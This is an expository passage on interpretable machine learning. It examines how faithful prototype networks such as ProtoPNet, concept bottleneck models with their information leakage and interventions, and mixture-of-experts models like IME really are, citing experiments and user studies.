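Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet mainly on CUB, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species. A convolutional network, then the usual kind of network for images, turns each photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each cell holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that represents one patch of the photograph. A prototype is a list of the same length, and ProtoPNet learns ten for each species, or 2,000 in all.

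To compare a prototype with a patch, ProtoPNet computes the squared distance d² between their two lists and converts it into a score:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. If ε is 0.0001, squared distances of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 give similarities of 0.69, 2.40 and 4.61. ProtoPNet computes this score for all 49 cells and keeps the highest, which measures how strongly the prototype is present anywhere in the photograph.

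Each species then gets a weighted sum of these scores. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a bird's head has a similarity of 6.499 to a prototype from the head of a red-bellied woodpecker. The weight is 1.180, so the head adds 7.669 points for that species. The wing adds 4.392 × 1.127 = 4.950 points, and a third prototype adds 3.890 × 1.108 = 4.310. With the remaining prototypes, the red-bellied woodpecker gets a total of 32.736 points. The red-cockaded woodpecker gets only 16.886, so the model correctly predicts a red-bellied woodpecker. The calculation has the same form as the loan scorecard, with pictures in place of facts about the applicant.

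Training has three stages. First, the convolutional network and the prototypes train together while the weights stay fixed, at 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and any other species. Two extra terms in the training objective pull at least one patch of each photograph towards a prototype of the right species and push all its patches away from prototypes of other species. Next, ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so that the user can see every prototype as a picture. Finally, the weights can change, but a penalty drives those between a prototype and other species towards zero. This sparsity discourages the model from choosing one species because the bird does not look like another.

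Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six opaque networks and compared each version with the original network. ProtoPNet was more accurate on the two oldest designs, by 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points, and less accurate on the other four, by 0.3 to 3.5 points. Its accuracy ranged from 76.1% to 80.2%. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the 85.1% of a strong opaque model of the time. But the combined model has 30 prototypes per species for the user to read, and combining three opaque networks would probably also have raised their accuracy. These figures are for photographs cropped to the bird. On full photographs, three ProtoPNets together reached 80.8%, while the best rival in the comparison reached 86.5%.

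### Why a correct sum can mislead

*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of prototype networks, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable. Its last layer is a simple linear model, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two but not the third, because an opaque network produces the numbers that ProtoPNet compares. For example, the head did add 7.669 points, but not necessarily because the two heads look alike.

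Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that ProtoPNet can rate patches as similar when they don't look alike to a person. They took photographs in which ProtoPNet had matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's head, then searched for small pixel changes, at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, that would move the match elsewhere. In one case, ProtoPNet then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than before. The altered photographs looked the same to people and ProtoPNet still classified them correctly, so the problem could not be detected from its accuracy.

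Such noise does not arise by accident, and Hoffmann and colleagues did not find this result very surprising. In their other, more realistic experiment, they saved the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as heavily compressed JPEG files, which leaves faint marks that people barely notice. After training, they tested ProtoPNet on compressed photographs of these species and then on the uncompressed originals. Similarity scores and accuracy both dropped sharply on the originals. ProtoPNet had learned to rely on the compression marks, but its explanation showed only a bird part beside a similar bird part. Something like this could happen in a hospital if most images of one disease came from the same scanner, and a doctor would be less likely than a birdwatcher to notice an odd match.

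The training objective only requires a photograph to be closer to the prototypes of its own class than to those of other classes, so a match need not look right to a person. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, trained a later prototype network, TesNet, on seven classes of cats, dogs and similar animals. With one prototype per class, it was about 88% accurate, although the prototypes looked very little like the patches they matched.

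The box that ProtoPNet draws on the photograph can also be in the wrong place. ProtoPNet enlarges the 7 × 7 map of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the highest-scoring 5% of pixels. If the high scores lie in two opposite corners, the rectangle covers nearly everything between them. Davoodi and colleagues show a case in which the high scores were on the background but the rectangle also included the animal, so a user would think the model had used the animal.

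Enlarging the map is also imprecise because each cell's numbers depend on an area of the photograph much larger than the cell. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022) checked some boxes with prototypical relevance propagation, which traces a prototype's score back through the network to individual pixels. For the red-breasted merganser, a duck, ProtoPNet's box showed the back of the head, but relevance propagation highlighted the beak. Relevance propagation is a post-hoc method and may itself be wrong. The example shows that the two explanations differ, but not how often ProtoPNet's boxes are misplaced.

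Sinhamahapatra and colleagues also tested ProtoPNet on artificial images, where they knew which shapes defined each class. In one set, all the prototypes for one class showed the background, yet the model's accuracy was high. In a simpler set, each class had two shapes of its own, but both of its prototypes showed the same shape. The model didn't need to learn the other shape, because one was enough to identify the class.

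### Whether people recognise the parts and the resemblance

Davoodi and colleagues tested six prototype networks with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They used images of birds, cars and the seven animal classes. Workers had to pass a qualification test, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed the check questions hidden among the tasks. The researchers outlined the area with high scores instead of drawing a rectangle around it, because rectangles can mislead.

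Most of the models change one part of ProtoPNet. Deformable ProtoPNet lets the pieces of a prototype shift position, SPARROW trains prototypes to be narrower and more distinct, and TesNet makes the prototypes of each class as independent of each other as possible. ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes. ProtoTree arranges them in a decision tree, which checks at each step whether a certain prototype is present in the image.

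In one test, workers saw two prototypes at a time and chose which better showed an identifying part of the animal or car. In another, they saw prototypes beside the patches that the models had matched to them, and chose the more similar pair. Workers could also answer "both" or "none" in these two tests. In the last, they saw an image with its ten highest-scoring prototypes and guessed which class the model had predicted. The table gives the percentage of prototypes or matches that workers selected, and the percentage of predictions they guessed correctly.

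| Model | Prototype shows an identifying part | Patch resembles prototype | Prediction guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | – |
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |

People accepted nearly all of TesNet's prototypes as identifying parts, so later designs can produce better pictures than ProtoPNet. But no model did well on resemblance, even though the test used the prototypes that mattered most for each prediction. TesNet did only slightly better than ProtoPNet, and the other four models did worse. The true rates may be somewhat higher, since the instructions asked for the closer pair and some workers may have picked one when both were acceptable. Even so, "this looks like that" is a poor description if people disagree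 with it more than half the time.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) found a similar gap when they asked people to rate how alike each prototype and its matched patch were. People's ratings had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the correlations were −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in another, and neither was statistically significant. The reported p-values are consistent with only about ten data points, so the ProtoPNet result is weak evidence by itself.

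Birds are hard to judge for people who don't know them, so Sinhamahapatra and colleagues trained the models on ImageNet-30, a set of 30 easily recognisable classes, and showed 15 people prototypes from ten of these classes. Participants named the correct class from its prototypes 98% of the time for ProtoPNet and 55% for ProtoTree. But when they judged the prototypes one by one, they found only 27% of ProtoPNet's and 20% of ProtoTree's totally useful for identifying the class. Some of the snowmobile prototypes, for instance, showed background. People can recognise a class from a few good prototypes, so the 98% accuracy is weak evidence that the rest were useful.

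ProtoTree did badly here, where the question was about guessing the class, but very well when Davoodi and colleagues asked about identifying parts. ProtoTree's prototypes do not belong to a single class, and those near the top of the tree help to sort many classes. A clear picture of an animal's ear can therefore be a good prototype for identifying parts but useless for guessing the class.

### Whether people can predict the model or catch its mistakes

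The high figures in the last column of the table come from a forward simulation test that workers could pass without looking at the pictures. Each prototype came with a class number and a confidence level based on its similarity score, so workers could just check which class number appeared most often with high confidence. ProtoPNet's high figures therefore show that people can follow how the model adds up similarity scores, but not necessarily that they understand the model well. ProtoPool did badly because each prototype came with three possible classes.

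Davoodi and colleagues also used only images for which the ten highest-scoring prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's prediction. Ten were enough for most of ProtoPNet's predictions on the bird data but only 12% of ProtoPool's. Even with 100 of its 202 prototypes, ProtoPool matched the full model's prediction only 39% of the time. ProtoPool has far fewer prototypes than ProtoPNet, but each of its decisions depends on many more of them.

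The HIVE experiments did not show participants the numbers. Kim, Meister and colleagues ran 19 studies of 50 people each, also on Mechanical Turk, and compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with two models explained by heatmaps, which colour the important regions of an image. One heatmap method, GradCAM, is post-hoc. The other, BagNet, is interpretable by design and adds up evidence from small regions. The researchers hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

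In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said whether they believed the prediction. They believed 73.2% of ProtoPNet's correct predictions, but also 53.6% of its incorrect ones. For GradCAM, the figures were 72.4% and 67.2%. ProtoPNet's explanations therefore helped people spot errors somewhat better than GradCAM's did.

In the distinction task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes and had to pick the correct class, so guessing would give 25%. When the model's prediction was correct, they succeeded in 54.5% of cases with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 71.2% with GradCAM, a post-hoc method. When the model behind GradCAM was wrong, however, success fell to 26.4%, no better than guessing. The study does not report a corresponding figure for ProtoPNet.

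ProtoTree's result was 33.8% on a much simplified task. The full tree has 511 decision nodes, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so participants made only the last two decisions on the path. They answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so their difficulty was more likely in judging whether a prototype was present in the photograph, which is again a judgment about resemblance.

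Davoodi and colleagues criticise HIVE for hiding the similarity scores, which the models use, and for relying on rectangles and detailed ratings. The criticism is fair if the aim is to test the whole explanation. But a user who needs the scores to tell which match is better is trusting how the network measures similarity, which nobody can inspect in ProtoPNet.

Participants in HIVE still valued the explanations. On average, they said they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. They rated their own understanding between "fair" and "good", and slightly lower after learning how they had done.

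### Several example patches per prototype

A single patch is ambiguous even when the match is sensible. A patch of blue feathers, for example, may stand for the colour, the texture or the shape of the wing. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) explains ProtoPNet's prototypes after training by measuring how much visual properties such as colour and texture matter to each one. This is a post-hoc explanation, which ProtoPNet was designed to avoid.

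Chen and Rudin later helped develop ProtoConcepts, an alternative that changes the model itself (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023, *This Looks Like Those*). Each prototype is a ball in the network's space of numbers instead of a single point. Every patch inside the ball gets the same similarity score, so the model can show the user any of the training patches it contains, and the user looks for what they have in common. For a male ruby-throated hummingbird, ProtoPNet's single patch suggests that the model detects a red throat, while the several patches in ProtoConcepts suggest something broader, including the grey head and the place where it meets the body.

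If the ball is too large, it contains patches with little in common, and if it is too small, it may contain none. In one version with 202 prototypes, a small starting radius left only 61 with any patches to display, and accuracy fell from 85.4% to 81.5% when the researchers removed the other 141. With a well-chosen radius, ProtoConcepts was about as accurate as the models it modified. On one base network, it scored 77.9% and ProtoPNet scored 78.0%.

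Ma and colleagues tested the change with two groups of about 50 people on Mechanical Turk. For each of ten photographs, participants saw explanations for the model's two most likely species, without the probabilities, and said which one the model had predicted. They were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% with ProtoPNet, which was no better than guessing. The difference was statistically significant, so showing several patches did help. However, the study used few photographs and did not test whether people could tell when the model was wrong.

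More examples also cannot correct a network that relies on compression marks, because all the patches in a ball may share marks that people do not see. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered images made ProtoPNet more robust to such noise but somewhat less accurate. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that users must still work out what the patches mean. Users would not have to do this with named concepts, but Ma and colleagues point out that some visual patterns, such as certain kinds of breast tissue in a mammogram, have no name.

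## Concept bottleneck models and information leakage

A concept bottleneck model might predict a bird's species from named concepts, such as "striped chest", instead of unnamed patches. Early models of this kind fell out of favor because ordinary deep networks were more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived the idea by making the concepts a layer of a deep network.

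The model has two parts. A concept encoder g turns the input x into one score per concept, and a label predictor f turns the scores into an answer:

prediction = f(g(x))

Koh and colleagues used the CUB bird photographs with 112 yes-or-no concepts, and knee x-rays with ten concepts, such as bone spurs, that radiologists use to grade arthritis. People have to label the concepts in the training images, but not in new ones.

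Suppose a photograph shows a song sparrow, a small brown bird with a striped chest, but g misses the stripes and gives "striped chest" a score of 0.1. "Brown wings" gets a score of 1. For two of the species, f might calculate

song sparrow = 4 × striped chest + 1 × brown wings

chipping sparrow = 2 × brown wings

The song sparrow gets 1.4 points and the chipping sparrow, which has a plain chest, gets 2, so the model predicts the wrong species. A birdwatcher who notices the stripes can change the score for stripes to 1, which raises the song sparrow's total to 5, and the model then predicts the correct species. Users can make this intervention if they can recognise stripes, even if they can't identify the species.

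### Three ways to train the two parts

In independent training, g learns to predict concepts from images, f learns to predict labels from the true concepts, and the two meet only after training. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's scores. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

label error + λ × concept error

where λ sets how much the concepts count. The table shows the share of birds that each model misclassified and its typical error on the x-rays, which have grades from 0 to 3.

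| Training | Birds misclassified | X-ray error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Opaque network | 17.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck did not reduce performance on the x-rays, where the sequential model needed about a quarter of the training data to match the opaque network. On the birds, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than six with the other two methods.

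Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by replacing predicted concepts with the true ones. Correcting two concepts per x-ray reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent models improved the most when all concepts were corrected, because their label predictor had been trained on true concepts. But a joint model with a small λ performed slightly worse when given the true concepts.

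In the joint and sequential bird models, the scores have no fixed upper limit, so "present" does not correspond to any particular number. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the scores on the training data for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". They call the bird results optimistic because the experiments assume that experts never misjudge a concept and that all birds of a species look the same. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) examines whether real users gain as much.

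### How a score can carry more than its concept

Lincoln's sparrow also has a striped chest, but its stripes are finer. Suppose g gives "striped chest" a score of 0.9 for song sparrows and 0.6 for Lincoln's sparrows. If the explanation shows every score above 0.5 as "present", the user sees the same thing for both birds. But f can still distinguish the species with a boundary at 0.75. If a user correctly confirms that a Lincoln's sparrow has a striped chest and sets the score to 1, the model changes its correct prediction to song sparrow.

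The extra information in the score is called leakage. InterpretCC's gate could encode a prediction in its choice of groups, and a concept bottleneck model can similarly encode one in the decimals of its scores.

Researchers define leakage with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A concept is supposed to reveal something about the label, so the definitions compare its score with its true value. Task leakage means that the score reveals more about the label than the true concept does. Concept-to-concept leakage means that it reveals more about another concept than the true concept does. If C_i is the true value of concept i, Ĉ_i is its score and Y is the label, then Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes these conditions as

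task leakage: I(Ĉ_i ; Y) > I(C_i ; Y)

concept-to-concept leakage: I(Ĉ_i ; C_j) > I(C_i ; C_j)

In a dataset with equal numbers of song sparrows and Lincoln's sparrows, "striped chest" is true of every bird, so the concept's true value provides 0 bits of information about the species. If the model's score for "striped chest" identifies the species every time, the score provides 1 bit. When the concept list also contains "buff chest", which is true only of Lincoln's sparrows, the "striped chest" score also reveals whether a bird has a buff chest.

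Leakage is hard to notice because it does not directly affect accuracy, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. In one of its examples, a model that recognises men in photographs had encoded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Its test for leakage takes the concepts least correlated with the label and compares two simple classifiers, one that predicts the label from the true values of these concepts and one that predicts it from the model's scores for them. If the second predicts better, the scores contain information that the concepts do not. The test also detects information spread over several scores, which a measure of one concept at a time can miss.

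### The case against leakage

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained x-ray models with a single concept each. A model given only the true value of that concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, not much worse than the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts, so the single score evidently contained far more information than the concept itself. Independent models had errors close to those of the models given true values, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only version that works as intended.

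Margeloiu and colleagues also used post-hoc methods to find which pixels affected each concept. For "wing pattern", the methods highlighted the whole bird, even in the independent model. They warn that these methods may not suit concept models. But every bird of a species has the same concept labels in the training data, so g can predict the wing pattern by recognising the head.

Joint training encourages leakage, because anything that helps f lowers the label error. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that leakage also occurs without joint training. The researchers removed all the fours and fives from a set of handwritten digit images and trained g to predict "is a four" and "is a five", so the correct answer was always no. Then they trained f to tell odd digits from even ones using only these two scores. It should have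 done no better than guessing, but it was right 69% of the time. Each score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary that g has learned, so it also contains information about the image's other properties. For example, a nine may get a slightly higher score for "is a four" than a zero, and f can learn from the difference.

Mahinpei and colleagues then removed a concept that the task needed. In an artificial dataset, the label was positive when at least two of three independent concepts were true. Two of the concepts alone allow an AUC (the chance that a positive case scores higher than a negative one) of at most 0.875. A joint model with only those two concepts reached 0.999, so it had encoded the third in the scores of the other two. A user who examined this model would also misjudge how much each concept matters.

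Rounding every score to 0 or 1 does not rule out leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes leakage to leaving scores unrounded, and rounding would make the two sparrows identical to f, but a long list of yes-or-no answers can still form a code. Eight answers can distinguish 256 cases, more than the 200 species in the bird data. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digits than one might expect. They also gave a model an extra unnamed score to hold the missing concept, but it often held something else, and the named scores still leaked. Forcing the concept representations to be uncorrelated did not prevent leakage either, since two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other.

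*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the problem to the training objective, which requires each score to predict its concept but doesn't prevent the score from containing other information. The paper's alternative also requires the concept to predict the score. The sparrow scores would fail this requirement because "striped chest" is true of both species, so it can't predict whether the score will be 0.6 or 0.9.

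### When the concept list is incomplete

Removing leakage lowers accuracy when the list lacks a concept that the task needs. If nothing on the list separates the two sparrows, a model without leakage can only guess between them. Its explanation is true and readable, but about half of its predictions for these birds are wrong. A model with leakage can tell them apart, but its explanation omits the information it used to do so.

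A list is complete if, for someone who knows all its concepts, the image adds no further information about the label:

I(Y ; X | C) ≈ 0

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept lists are almost never complete, because labelling is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a later task will need. Language models can propose concepts automatically, but models built on these lists still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks. Ma and colleagues also point out that some useful patterns have no name.

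One solution is a side channel, which passes unnamed information from the image to f alongside the concept scores. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed one in 2022 so that the concept scores would not have to carry that information. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues object in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) that part of the prediction then bypasses the concepts. Koh and colleagues had already noted that the side channel may contain its own evidence about a concept. A user who corrects the "striped chest" score may then change only one of the places where the model represents stripes.

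### Benign leakage and the intervention loss

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can do harm but rejects the view that it always does. In this account, leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency means that the model's extra information R contains everything in the image that bears on the label and is missing from the concepts:

I(Y ; R | C) ≈ I(Y ; X | C)

Localisation means that whatever a concept contributes to the prediction sits in the part of the representation that an intervention changes. If C̄_i is that part for concept i, R_i is the extra information stored with it, and the subscript −i stands for all the other concepts, the condition is

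I(Y ; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y ; C_i | C_−i)

The first condition protects accuracy and the second is meant to protect interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga adds an intervention loss to training to encourage both. The method replaces all the concept scores with their true values, leaves the extra information unchanged, and penalises f for any remaining error in the label.

For the sparrows, f must therefore also classify birds whose "striped chest" score is exactly 1 for both species. A boundary at 0.75 no longer helps, so f has to use the extra information to tell the species apart. If a user later confirms the stripes, the prediction should then stay the same. The loss directly encourages only sufficiency. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localisation follows because neural networks tend to learn the simplest solution, and keeping each concept in one place is simpler than encoding it twice. This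 is a hypothesis, but one experiment supports it. An otherwise opaque network, trained with the intervention loss but without direct training on concepts, began to respond to interventions on 22 of its neurons. These neurons also came to track the corresponding concepts, with an average AUC of 80.8%.

The main test compared two models that had only 22 of the bird concepts. The first was an independent model, which has very little leakage. The second added 500 unnamed numbers to the 22 concept scores and used the intervention loss. It identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for the independent model, and gained more from interventions. The two models' concept scores were almost equally accurate, with average AUCs of 93.7% and 93.9%.

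Espinosa Zarlenga then checked whether the two models used the concepts in the same way by comparing their five largest weights for each species, since f is a weighted sum in both. On average, the models shared 4.31 of the five. Two independent models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45. Without the intervention loss, the model with 500 extra numbers shared only 2.01 with the independent model. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that if the independent model counts as interpretable, it is unclear why the leaky one should not.

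The gain in accuracy is more than twice the 10.9 points that participants in the HIVE study wanted before they would give up explanations altogether in high-risk uses. But the experiment deliberately used a very short concept list. With all 112 concepts, Koh and colleagues' independent model identified 76.0% of the birds. The training details differed, but the comparison suggests that labelling more concepts could have recovered much of the same accuracy.

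### Whether these measures test faithfulness

Espinosa Zarlenga calls the measures proxies and uses them because earlier work did. None of them can establish that the explanation is faithful. AUC depends only on whether images with a concept get higher scores than images without it. If every plain-chested bird scores below 0.5, the scores of 0.6 and 0.9 give a perfect AUC while still revealing the species. Koh and colleagues' results also suggest that accurate concepts don't establish faithfulness, since joint training gave the most accurate bird concepts of their three methods.

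The overlap in the largest weights leaves out all the smaller ones. Suppose five concepts have weights of 2, the 500 unnamed numbers have weights of 0.1, and the values of the concepts and unnamed numbers all range from 0 to 1. The concepts can add at most 10 points to a species' score, but the unnamed numbers can add up to 50. The five largest weights would all belong to concepts even if the unnamed numbers determined most predictions.

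Interventions are a better test because they change something inside the model and measure the effect. If accuracy rises when the true concepts replace the predicted ones, f uses the concepts, but this doesn't show how much it relies on other information. The sufficiency measure from *ERASER* suggests a way to test that: one would keep the 22 concept scores, replace the 500 other numbers with their averages, and count how many predictions stay the same. If few do, a list of concepts is a poor account of how the model reached its answers.

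Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the complaint about interpretability cannot be refuted because its proponents have not defined interpretability. But Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness is clear enough to apply here, and by that definition an explanation that omits 500 inputs is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list of concepts cannot fully explain the predictions of even a model without leakage. This seems to confuse the prediction with the label. If f receives only the twenty-two concepts, they determine what it predicts, even though they may not determine the bird's species.

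The more practical argument is that a partial explanation is still useful, and that experts often give partial reasons too. This is reasonable as long as users know the explanation is partial. A birdwatcher who reads "striped chest, brown wings" and knows that the model also used 500 unnamed numbers will not assume that those two concepts alone determined the prediction.

### Corrections that make predictions worse

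The intervention loss trains the model for users who correct every concept, but a radiologist or birdwatcher will usually correct only one or two. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when users correct only some of the concepts.

They proved that corrections can do any amount of harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency comes arbitrarily close to holding. This is because f can learn to rely on a wrong concept score in combination with the extra information. Suppose g often misses the stripes on song sparrows that face away from the camera. During training, f may learn that "no stripes" together with a certain pattern in the extra numbers means song sparrow. If the user corrects the stripes and the extra numbers stay the same, f receives a combination that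 was rare or absent in its training, and its answer may get worse. Espinosa Zarlenga had already acknowledged that the two conditions alone could not guarantee useful interventions, because the effect of an intervention also depends on f.

To find out how often this happens, Verghese and colleagues made 80 lists of 50 bird concepts and trained models with a side channel on each. They corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With the intervention loss, correcting all 50 concepts improved the predictions on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the model's average error was at some point higher than before any correction. Harm was more common when the list left out more of the information the task needed.

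Their remedy is a further training penalty that applies whenever correcting one more concept increases the error. It reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4%, and accuracy barely changed (78.1%, against 78.2% with the intervention loss alone). Any increase in average error counts as harm, however small, so the shares of harmful orders with and without this penalty both overstate the problem. With the intervention loss alone, the largest increase as concepts were corrected averaged 0.0054, about a quarter of the harm that full correction did to a model without either penalty. The new penalty reduced it to 0.0004. Still, a user who corrects one concept in one photograph cannot know whether that correction will help.

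### Penalising leakage directly

Moreau and colleagues take the opposite approach and train the model to avoid leakage. One of their tasks is to classify news articles from a picture and a short text. In an early version of one model, the score for "athletic performance" was highest for sport, as it should be, but it also differed between articles on food, music and technology, for which it should hardly matter. This leakage helped f separate topics that have nothing to do with athletics.

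Their penalty estimates how much more each score reveals about the label than the true concept does, as a share of the total uncertainty about the label. On the news data, it lowered this measure of task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 98.0%. Concept-to-concept leakage also fell, although the penalty does not target it. Moreau and colleagues also replaced the weighted sum in f with a separate curve for each concept. A concept's effect can then level off once its score is high enough, so there is less need for g to leak information that a weighted sum could not use. In their comparison of four concept models on the news data, only their model kept improving as they corrected more concepts, while one of the leakier models got worse.

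The news task has only four topics and 195 concepts, so the concept list may have left out little information. On a harder task with 15 bird species, the smaller version of the penalized model reached 79.3%, against 91.3% for the opaque network. The penalty is probably not the main cause of this gap, because the other concept models, including a leakier one, scored between 66% and 70%. With a larger underlying network, the gap was 10.5 points. In that setting, the independent model leaked less than the penalized one.

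### Concepts that do not match their names

A model without leakage can still mislead if its concept scores measure something other than the named concepts. In Moreau and colleagues' news data, a language model proposed the list of concepts, and other models, rather than human annotators, calculated how closely each picture and text matched each concept. The penalty then used these values as ground truth.

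Many recent models depend on labels of this kind. Post-hoc concept bottleneck models keep a trained network unchanged and add a concept layer followed by a new label predictor. The concepts are part of the model's computation, not a separate explanation of it as "post-hoc" might suggest. The layer learns its concepts either from another set of labelled images or from labels generated by a vision-language model, which relates images to text.

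In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the models' concepts with random combinations of the network's internal values. On a standard dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, models with real concept names were only marginally more accurate than models with the same number of random "concepts". Random concepts can work because a label predictor can recover the internal values from their combinations. For example, from the scores a + b and a − b, it can recover a and b and then work as the original network did. Accuracy is therefore almost no evidence that the concepts mean what their names suggest.

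To test whether concept scores match their names, Schmalwasser and colleagues used artificial images of single objects with known concepts, such as a red striped square. They compared the trained label predictor with a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right. When the concept layer had learned from visually different images, the trained predictor was 100% accurate but the fixed rule was only 21% accurate. When the labels came from Grounding DINO, a system that detects objects from text descriptions, the trained predictor was again 100% accurate, but the fixed rule fell to 4%, barely above guessing. The trained predictor had learned to get the right class from scores that did not match their names.

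Schmalwasser and colleagues use "faithful" to mean that the scores match the true concepts, which is narrower than an accurate description of how the model reached its prediction. They note that leakage and a lack of faithfulness in this sense can each occur without the other. The 4% is an extreme case, since Grounding DINO had learned from natural photographs and the test images were plain shapes on a white background.

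The kind of error in the labels mattered more than the number of errors. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the correct labels at random, the fixed rule still reached 98%, because random mistakes largely cancel out during training. Mistakes that follow a pattern, such as labelling "boat" wherever there is water, do not cancel out, and finding them requires true concept labels for at least some images. For models that learn from another image collection, Schmalwasser and colleagues train a simple classifier to tell that collection apart from the new task's images, which requires no concept labels for the new task. In the artificial data, the more easily the classifier separated the two collections, the less accurate the concepts were on the new images, with a correlation above 0.9.

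## Mixtures of simple experts

InterpretCC shows which inputs each expert receives, but the experts are opaque. Other mixtures use experts that a person can read, such as a weighted sum, a small decision tree or a logical rule. A gate sends each case to one expert, so the user has to read only that one to understand the prediction. These designs assume that a pattern too complicated for one simple model may be simple within each part of the data. For example, on ordinary days a shop's sales might depend mostly on the number of customers, while before a holiday they might depend mostly on promotions.

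Some of these systems keep an opaque expert for difficult cases, so their designers report coverage, the percentage of cases that go to a readable expert. Those cases count as explained even if nobody can tell why the gate chose that expert.

### Readable and opaque gates

*Interpretable Mixture of Experts* (Ismail, Arik and colleagues, 2022) introduces IME, a system for tables and time series. Its experts are linear formulas or soft decision trees, which replace each yes-or-no split with a gradual one. The gate gives every expert a probability, and after training IME uses only the most probable one. If the data have a time order, the gate also receives the experts' recent errors.

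A gate can easily end up sending nearly all inputs to a few experts, which then train faster and get chosen even more. IME's training objective therefore includes a penalty for neglecting experts. Other terms can push the experts toward different predictions and discourage switching between them at every time step. A second training stage updates only the gate.

If the gate is also a linear formula, the whole model can fit in a few lines. Ismail and colleagues show an example for electricity use, with three past readings a, b and c, and the recent errors e₁ and e₂ of two experts:

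score 1 = −0.05a + 0.03b + 0.90c + 0.38e₁ − 0.06e₂

score 2 = −0.03a + 0.11b + 0.08c + 0.23e₁ + 0.05e₂

if score 1 is higher, forecast = −0.049a − 0.29b + 1.17c

otherwise, forecast = −0.081a − 0.23b + 1.13c

Suppose the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, and both errors are 0.1. The scores are 0.56 and 0.12, so the first expert makes the forecast, which is 0.53. The second would have forecast 0.52, so the choice makes little difference. A careful reader may also notice that, oddly, a larger error by the first expert raises its own score more than the second expert's, which makes the gate more likely to choose it. The effect is small here, but it would be very hard to find in an opaque gate.

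The models in the accuracy tests were much larger. For electricity, IME had ten linear experts, each using the past 336 hourly readings, so even one expert had hundreds of weights. IME's error for forecasts 24 hours ahead was 0.158 with either kind of gate, against 0.159 for the best opaque network and 0.167 for a single linear formula.

The gate mattered far more on retail data from 1,115 Rossmann stores, where the task was to predict daily sales from 30 inputs. The mixtures in the table have 20 readable experts, and the last three also have a neural network as an opaque expert. The error is the root mean squared error.

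| Model | Gate | Cases with a readable expert | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear formula | none | 100% | 1,499 |
| One soft tree | none | 100% | 1,181 |
| Linear experts | readable | 100% | 1,299 |
| Tree experts | readable | 100% | 821 |
| Linear experts | opaque | 100% | 671 |
| Tree experts | opaque | 100% | 548 |
| Linear experts and a neural network | readable | 18% | 453 |
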